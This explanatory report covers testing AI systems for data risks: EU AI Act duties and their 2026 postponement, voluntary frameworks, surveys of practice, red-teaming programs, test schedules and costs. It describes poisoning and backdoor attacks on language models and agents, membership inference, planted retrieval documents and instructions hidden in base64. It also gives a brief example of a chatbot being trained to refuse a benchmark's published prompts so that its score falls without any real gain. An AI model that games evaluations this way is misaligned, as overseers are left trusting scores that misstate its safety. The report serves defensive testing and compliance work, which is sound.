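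Under Article 10, the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) must manage its training, validation and test data properly. It must record where the data came from and how it labeled and cleaned it, and check it for harmful biases and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The Act sets no maximum error rate, so a hospital supplier with 0.5% wrong labels isn't automatically breaking the law, but one that never looked for wrong labels would have trouble arguing that it had done its best. Careless cleaning can also cause a violation if the remaining data no longer represents the people the system will serve.

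Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several attacks specific to AI:

- data poisoning, which the Act describes as manipulation of the training dataset
- model poisoning, which affects pretrained components
- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality

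A company that builds a hiring tool on a downloaded open-weight model would therefore have reason to scan the model for backdoors, run a controlled poisoning test on its own fine-tuning data, and measure how much the finished model reveals about past applicants, though the Act names none of these tests.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set themselves before testing. The technical documentation must include test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, and providers must keep it for ten years. Breaching these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

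The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before the deadline. It took effect on July 27. The law firm Cooley explains that the technical standards companies needed to demonstrate compliance weren't ready. These dates now apply:

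- **December 2, 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit. The original date was August 2, 2026.
- **August 2, 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The original date was August 2, 2027.

A system already on the market before its date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the system is meant for public authorities, it must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. (Cooley lists 2030 as a new deadline, but the original Act already contained it.)

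Developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, have had separate duties since August 2, 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The duties for the most capable models include adversarial testing.

The Omnibus also makes it legally easier to test data for bias, although the change doesn't oblige anyone to do so. To check whether a filter removes more records from one ethnic group than from another, a tester needs to know people's ethnicity, which EU privacy law treats as especially sensitive. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Act's exception for using such data to detect bias previously covered only providers of high-risk systems and now extends to other AI systems and models. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the company has to consider non-sensitive or synthetic data first, restrict access to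 the sensitive data, and delete it promptly.

### Voluntary standards and guidance

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles and regular reviews through which a company controls its AI work. Several of its controls require the company to define what quality its data needs, record where the data came from, and document how it prepared the data. Another control covers verification and validation. For a tester, this means writing down the criteria for a pass, running the test, and keeping the result.

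An outside auditor can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate covers how the company manages AI. The auditor doesn't have to look for backdoors in the company's models, so the certificate isn't evidence that a particular model has none.

CISA's *AI Data Security* (May 2025), written with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is more specific about data. It covers an unreliable data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, in which the data a system receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data. A tester who follows the guidance would compare each downloaded file with the publisher's cryptographic fingerprint, check digital signatures on later changes, look for anomalies before training, and keep comparing new inputs with the original data.

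The fingerprint check helps against attackers who buy a web domain listed in a dataset, but only if the publisher computed the fingerprint before the attack.

Voluntary practices can become hard to refuse once a regulator asks about them. A framework from the OCC (2026), the US agency that supervises national banks, gives examiners a structure for evaluating how banks use AI. It covers data governance, privacy, testing, documentation and independent challenge of the bank's own work. A bank that never tested its fraud model for poisoned data may have to explain this to an examiner, even though the test isn't in any statute.

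### The OWASP and MITRE lists

OWASP's Top 10 for large language model applications ranks common security problems. The 2025 edition includes sensitive information disclosure, data and model poisoning, system prompt leakage, and weaknesses in the systems that retrieve documents for a model. Each entry describes the problem, gives attack scenarios and suggests defenses. For poisoning, OWASP recommends tracking the origin of data, versioning datasets to make changes visible, and watching the training loss and the model's behavior for signs of tampering.

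MITRE ATLAS catalogs the steps attackers take, from gathering information about a target to causing harm. It includes techniques for poisoning training data, inferring whether a record was in the training data, and planting documents for retrieval, along with case studies such as the VirusTotal poisoning described earlier. A tester can cross out the techniques that are impossible against the system and try to reproduce the rest. Poisoning by a dishonest employee should stay on the list even if outsiders can't add training data.

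Neither list has a pass mark. Both are useful for noticing a forgotten risk, but testing one attack per entry covers very little of most entries. "Data and model poisoning" alone includes flipped labels, visible triggers, triggers based on a topic, and hidden preferences with no trigger.

### From requirements to tests

The table pairs typical requirements with tests from the earlier sections. Companies often call this a mapping or crosswalk. The pairings are suggestions, since none of these documents requires the specific test listed.

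| Requirement | Suitable test | Record to keep | What the test leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10: data as free of errors as possible | Range rules, confident learning and a search for duplicates | Fingerprint of the dataset, rules, each correction, and removals per group | Whether most labels in a category are wrong in the same way |
| AI Act, Article 15: data poisoning | Controlled poisoning test, with and without the filter | Number of planted examples, random seeds, attack success rate and clean accuracy | Whether someone has already poisoned the data |
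| AI Act, Article 15: poisoned pretrained components | Backdoor scan, plus tests on the inputs the system will really receive | Fingerprint of the model file, scanner version and suspected triggers | Whether there is a backdoor of a kind the scanner can't find |
| AI Act, Article 15: attacks on confidentiality | Extraction and membership inference | Number of attempts, and true positive rate at a low false positive rate | Whether a stronger attack would reveal more |
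| NIST framework, Measure: performance in conditions like real use | Search for test questions in the training data, then a test on new questions | Length of matching word sequences, and scores with and without the matches | Whether the model saw paraphrases or translations |
| ISO/IEC 42001: documented validation | Any of these tests, with a limit set beforehand | The limit, the person who approved it, the date and the result | Whether the limit was strict enough |
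| CISA guidance: integrity of data | Comparison of fingerprints and signatures | Source, download date and fingerprint | Whether the original was already poisoned |
| OWASP list: sensitive information disclosure | Fake customer records with random markers | Requests, replies and what the search returned | Whether other wordings would work, or the model paraphrases secrets |
| MITRE ATLAS: poisoned documents for retrieval | Planted false document | How often the search found it and how often the answer relied on it | Whether a better-disguised document would do more harm |

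The records go out of date as data changes and attackers develop new methods. A new batch of forum posts, for example, can make last month's poisoning test irrelevant. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. NIST says the proof supports a move to continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. Each record should therefore state which changes to the data, model or application would require a new test.

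### Better safety or more paperwork

People who work with these frameworks disagree about how much such mappings help. Marks, a consultant who has spent years assessing technology risks, warns that organizations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that it covered the right risk. Marks also points to the draft AI 200-2's discussion of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being useful once it becomes a target. For example, a team under pressure to lower its score on garak could train its chatbot to refuse garak's published prompts. The score would fall, but an attacker who reworded the prompts might succeed as often as before.

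Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations, and that the claim is only as sound as those evaluations. Mapping tests to a framework's requirements can make weak tests look official. For example, a company could enter a score from garak's error-prone detectors next to "Article 15" and satisfy a reader who checks only that every row has an entry.

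Legal requirements don't even guarantee that companies will publish the required documentation. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers have a lot of discretion over whether the law covers their tools, so the low number doesn't prove that the others broke it, and the law's effect is very hard to judge from outside.

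Supporters can answer that a written requirement makes people look for problems they would otherwise miss, and makes it harder to ignore what they find. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) proposes a system in which software checks each test result against a preset threshold. Any failure immediately creates an exception record and an obligation to fix the problem. This deals with one of Marks's concerns, because a bad result can't be filed away without follow-up. However, in the paper's own example, a system can still pass overall with a score of 90% while one of its risks fails. A manager who reads only the overall score would miss that failure, so the exceptions have to appear next to the score.

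Records also let other people find mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan exposed the errors in the civil war studies by rerunning the analyses, which they couldn't have done from a one-page statement that the models had passed validation.

There is little direct evidence on whether companies that follow these frameworks have fewer poisoned models or data leaks. Medicine has better evidence on a similar question, and it is mixed. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues found that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals introduced a checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues studied 101 hospitals after the province required them to report their checklist use. Nearly all reported using one, but deaths fell only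 from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The hospitals in the first study had volunteered and trained their staff, which may explain part of the gap. Neither study followed hospitals without the checklist over the same period, so other changes could have affected both results. If AI frameworks work similarly, a company that adopts one because its engineers want to find poisoned data will probably benefit more than a company that needs a completed table for a customer. An auditor can get some idea of which kind of company it is auditing by rerunning the tests in two or three rows of the table and asking to see a test that failed and what the company changed afterwards.

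## How developers run the tests and what they cost in time

Evidence on how many developers test their AI models for data-related risks is patchy. Much of it is old, and newer studies mostly cover applications rather than training data. Even less is known about how long the tests take, so a team planning its first tests will have to estimate much of the time itself.

### Surveys from before 2025

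Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who worked with AI. They asked participants whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems, and 17.3% said yes. However, only five replies described an attack on machine learning itself, and two of those (1.4% of participants) described poisoning. In one case, workers labeling training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

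Participants who considered poisoning irrelevant most often said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data. The sabotage case shows that this argument is weak, because the labelers already had access to the data.

Grosse and colleagues recruited partly in online communities for AI practitioners, including one for users of the ART library, so their participants probably knew more about attacks on machine learning than most developers do. Even so, only 28.7% reported any knowledge of such attacks. In an older survey by Boenisch and colleagues, summarized in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important, but 24% had heard of none of the common attacks listed.

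For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 practitioners in India, Africa and the United States. They found that 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early fault in the data caused compounding problems later.

In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) found that people with a security education worried more about attacks, while a machine learning education made no clear difference. But they surveyed only 12 professionals and recruited some of them at a conference in 2023, three years before the paper was published. All these results are now out of date, because they describe developers before AI agents became common.

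### What open-source projects test in 2026

Reading a project's code is more reliable than asking its developers what they do. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 open-source AI agents, each with at least 100 stars on GitHub in May 2026. The categories overlap:

| Kind of test in the project | Projects | Share |
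|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or attack scenarios | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt injection, jailbreak or similar attacks | 8 | 5.1% |

A password or access key could leak through the configuration in 155 of the projects, and 99 of those had some code for managing or hiding such secrets. Dai and colleagues recorded only whether a test or safeguard existed, not whether it worked. Developers may also run private tests that aren't in the public code. The study did not count poisoning experiments or membership inference separately.

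*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 74% of teams still rely on human evaluation to check results. Two teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labeling data for their tests because no suitable public data existed.

Download counts are a poor measure of how widely a tool is used, because automated systems often download a package again each time they test a change. A company that did this 50 times a day would account for 1,500 downloads a month, so 19 such companies could produce all of ART's 27,716 downloads in 30 days. A long list of available tools doesn't show use either. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) cataloged 390 tools for auditing AI, but finding out which ones auditors used in their daily work required interviews with 35 practitioners.

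### Microsoft's tests of 100 products

Microsoft is the best-documented user of an open-source tool, PyRIT, which it wrote itself. By October 2024, its AI red team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 generative AI products. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that the growing number of products made fully manual testing impractical. The team therefore built PyRIT to automate attacks and repeat them many times, which shows how often each one works.

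Even with automation, people choose which risks to test, and specialists judge replies about subjects such as medicine and cybersecurity, where AI judges are less reliable. The team also saves time by leaving out tests that a model is unlikely to fail. For example, a small model that can't read base64, a way of encoding text, doesn't need a test with instructions hidden in base64.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that PyRIT helped the team find serious problems more quickly, but they don't report hours or costs from before and after the team adopted it. Their account shows that a large company uses the tool heavily, but not how much time another company would save.

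### Singapore's pilot and sandbox

The most useful figures on effort come from a pilot that the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit owned by Singapore's media and technology regulator, launched in February 2025. The pilot paired 17 organizations with 16 specialist testing firms to test AI applications that were in use or intended for use. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that many of the tests took the organization and testing firm a total of 50–100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. Most testers used only a few hundred test cases because they had spent so much time deciding what to test and how.

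Two cases that included tests for data leaks give more detail:

| Application | Test cases | Testing firm | Organization being tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's internal chatbot | More than 1,600 | Three roles | Three managers and the compliance and audit team |
| Thai bank group's staff assistant | 1,276 | Fewer than three people, about two weeks | Two people, about four weeks |

The manufacturer's whole project took two weeks, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025). The testers sent requests so quickly that they exceeded the chatbot's rate limit and temporarily shut down its connection. Pacing the requests would have added little time, since 1,600 requests take 27 minutes at 60 a minute.

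In the Thai case, described in *Jingjai*, the organization being tested put in more time than the testing firm, so a budget that covers only the tester's fee would miss much of the cost. The 1,276 test cases combined 11 threats, 29 attack techniques and four language formats for the prompts, so there were 29 cases for each threat in each format. If none of 29 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be almost 10%. The testers repeated some attacks to catch failures that occur only sometimes.

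Attacks in Thai written with Roman letters succeeded less often only because the assistant didn't fully understand them, so the lower success rate doesn't mean it was safer. A tester can catch this problem by first checking that the application answers ordinary questions in the same language.

The pilot led to a permanent program, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which started in July 2025. Participants have three months to finish the tests and write a case study. By May 2026, the program had supported tests of 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation (2026). That matches the 17 from the pilot plus 13 new ones. Singapore also announced a scheme to accredit testing firms.

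Under the rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), participants publish their methods and effort but can keep the results confidential, so the sandbox doesn't show how often applications fail. Testing firms also have little reason to publicize a failed project, since they join partly to find customers.

The program isn't strong evidence for open-source tools either, because participants don't have to use them and ten of the pilot's 16 testers ran their own proprietary platforms. The four main risks in the sandbox's guidance are data disclosure, false answers, undesirable content and adversarial prompts, so data poisoning isn't among them. None of the pilot's summary, Microsoft's account or the study of agent projects describes a company running a controlled poisoning experiment on its own product before release.

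### Which tests to run when

Participants in the pilot wanted testing to become part of normal development, according to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*. Running every test after every change would take too long, so a sensible arrangement has three stages. For the support chatbot trained on forum posts, it might look like this:

| When | Tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| After every change | Rules for new data, file fingerprints, and 60 requests for fake customer records | A few minutes |
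| Every night | A full garak scan, the planted false document, and searches for duplicates and test questions | A few hours |
| Before a major release, or when the training data or model changes | A poisoning experiment, extraction and membership tests, and human review | Days |

The first stage has 60 requests, 30 for a customer's own record and 30 for someone else's. If a reply takes five seconds and the tester sends ten requests at once, all 60 take 30 seconds. At the same speed, a nightly scan with 20,000 replies would take 2.8 hours. If each reply used 500 tokens and a million tokens cost $1, the scan would cost $10 a night. Prices vary widely, however. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) named the cost of queries as a reason to make large experiments more efficient.

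The test schedule should depend on what changed. A new button color doesn't need a privacy audit, but adding 500 forum posts to the training data could justify a new poisoning test even if the code hasn't changed. A new document in the chatbot's search index needs at least the leak test, because it could contain a salary list.

### What should stop a release

A test should block a release if its result is clear and the possible harm is serious. For less certain results, developers should open a ticket that requires someone to investigate by a set date.

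| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| A reply or search result contains another customer's marker | Block |
| A model file doesn't match the publisher's fingerprint | Block |
| A required column is missing from new training data | Block training on that data |
| The finished model exceeds a limit that the company set before the test | Block |
| A backdoor scanner flags a downloaded model | Hold the model until someone has tested the suspected trigger |
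| Confident learning flags 40 labels | Ticket |
| The share of near duplicates rises from 2% to 3% | Ticket |
| The failure rate from a keyword detector rises from 4% to 5% | Ticket |

The last result could reflect a real decline or a different mix of detector errors. The company also needs the previous release's result for comparison. AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) lists among its lessons that an attack success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline.

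Sometimes a company will have a good reason to release a model despite a failed test. The person responsible for the risk should then record the reason and an expiry date for the exception, because without one a temporary exception can easily become permanent.

### False alarms and flaky tests

If a blocking test often fails for no good reason, developers will learn to ignore it. Suppose an AI judge reads 300 harmless replies after every change and wrongly reports a leak in 0.1% of them. The chance of at least one false alarm is:

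1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

If the AI judge runs after every change, a team that makes 40 changes a week will get about ten false alarms. At 20 minutes each, investigating them takes almost three and a half hours a week. A search for random markers has almost no false alarms, so it is a much better test to run after every change. The AI judge can run at night and open tickets.

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Flaky tests were a problem long before language models. In *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (2016), Micco reported that they were involved in 84% of the cases where a test at Google went from passing to failing.

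Many teams rerun a failed test and accept a pass. That may be reasonable after a network failure, but it is dangerous when testing for leaks. Suppose a chatbot reveals another customer's record in 2% of attempts. A test with 30 requests has a 45% chance of catching the leak. If the team reruns a failed test and accepts a pass, the chance of stopping the release falls to 21%.

IMDA, the Singapore regulator that owns the AI Verify Foundation, held a challenge in which more than 80 people tried to get data out of AI applications. One of its first observations was that applications may not protect data reliably because their outputs vary (IMDA, 2026). A team should block the release after one confirmed leak, even if the same request doesn't leak data every time. It should repeat the request only to measure how often the leak occurs.

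Changes to a supplier's model can also make results look flaky. If a test passes on Monday and fails on Tuesday although the company changed nothing, the supplier may have updated the model overnight. Recording the model version with each result helps developers identify such updates, and some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version for a while.

### The budget for 72 jobs

The 72-job poisoning experiment on an image classifier is small enough for most companies to run. If each job takes 20 minutes, the total is 72 × 20 = 1,440 minutes, or 24 machine-hours. Eight workers can finish it in three hours, running nine rounds of 20 minutes. Each worker needs its own GPU, because eight workers sharing one would mostly slow each other down.

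The experiment can take even less time, because 24 of the jobs only fine-tune a model that an earlier job saved. If these take five minutes each, the total falls to 18 machine-hours, or two and a quarter hours on eight workers.

The 24 GPU-hours cost $48 at an assumed price of $2 per hour. An engineer who spends 20 hours writing the tasks, fixing mistakes and reading the results costs $2,000 at $100 an hour. Halving the computing time would save $24, but reusing last month's tasks might save more than $1,000.

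### Models too large to retrain

Pretraining a large language model 72 times, however, takes far more computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token. The next table is based on an assumed GPU speed of 400 trillion useful operations per second and an assumed price of $2 an hour. The first two models are the smallest and largest in the study by Souly and colleagues, and the third is the example from NIST's taxonomy.

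| Weights | Training tokens | GPU-hours for one run | Cost of 72 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 30 | $4,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 14,000 | $2 million |
| 520 billion | 11 trillion | 24 million | $3.4 billion |

Developers can train small models on samples of a large model's data, with different amounts of poison added, and look for a pattern that might also hold for the large model. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size they tested produce gibberish, which supports this approach.

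Tests on a small model can understate a risk. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in agents worked far less often in the smallest model than in the largest, so a developer who tested only the smallest would have badly underestimated the danger. Small models also memorize less, so testing them can make privacy risks look smaller than they are. Testing three or more sizes shows whether the problem grows with size, although the trend may not continue up to the full-size model.

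Fine-tuning tests often don't need stand-ins. Suppose the company with the support chatbot fine-tunes a model with 8 billion weights on 10,000 posts of 300 tokens each, going through them three times. By the same rule of thumb, this takes one GPU about 18 minutes. All 72 runs would take about 22 GPU-hours, slightly less than the image experiment, and the company could use the real model. Loading the model and collecting its answers would add some time.

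### Whether testing slows development

The claim that data tests don't have to slow development is plausible for the first two stages. If a company's ordinary software tests take ten minutes after each change, a three-minute leak test can run alongside them without making anyone wait longer. A nightly scan runs when few people are working.

The claim is harder to believe for a company's first full assessment. The pilot's two to four weeks would not fit into a two-week release schedule unless the company tested one version while developing the next. Some of that work, such as agreeing on the risks and getting access for the testers, is only necessary once. Applications without detailed logs need extra work. AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) recommends designing logging and traceability into the system from the start.

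However, the hours developers spend on testing don't measure how long it delays a release. One hour of testing might delay a release by a week if the only person who can approve the results is on vacation, and fifty hours might not delay it at all. Researchers would have to compare similar projects with and without the tests to measure delay, which none of the studies described above did.

Savings from early detection are also unproven. People in software often say that faults cost many times more to fix when found late. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), looked for this effect in 171 software projects and found no consistent evidence of it. Those weren't AI projects, though, and a fault in training data can be unusually expensive to fix because the model may need retraining. For example, a small trial might have caught the bug in the GPT-3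 researchers' filter before training, but the average saving can't be estimated from one case.

A company can calculate how many leaks the tests would have to prevent to cover their cost. For example, if the tests cost $2,000 per release and a serious leak would cost $200,000, they pay for themselves if they prevent one such leak in every 100 releases. Nobody has good figures for how often leaks would happen without the tests, so the company can only judge whether preventing that many seems believable.

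### Keeping the tests working

The tests also need maintenance. New versions of a library can break old scripts. Someone has to update the range rules when the business changes, replace prompts that the model now refuses, and check a sample of the detectors' results by hand. If this takes four hours a month, that is 48 hours a year, about as much as one of the pilot's smaller tests. A company that doesn't set aside time for this work may have a test that always passes because it no longer connects to the application.

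### Contracts that restrict testing

A company that uses a supplier's model may not be allowed to run all of these tests, because the terms of use can forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, extract training data or exceed rate limits. The supplier may also be unable to tell a tester who sends thousands of attack prompts from a real attacker.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that such terms discourage legitimate safety research because researchers fear legal action or losing their accounts. They asked AI companies to promise protection for researchers who test in good faith. A business customer has more at stake than most researchers, since a suspended account could also shut down the product its own customers use.

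It is safest to settle these points in writing before testing:

- which attacks the tester may run, and from which accounts
- how many requests the tester may send per minute
- whether the tester may upload deliberately poisoned data to a fine-tuning service
- who may see the results, and whether the company can publish them
- how much notice the supplier gives before changing the model

Using a separate account for testing reduces the risk that a company will lose the account that runs its product, though the supplier may suspend both. A company can also test an open-weight model on its own machines, where no supplier can cut off access. The company still has to read the license, and its results apply to the supplier's online service only if that service runs the same weights with the same filters.
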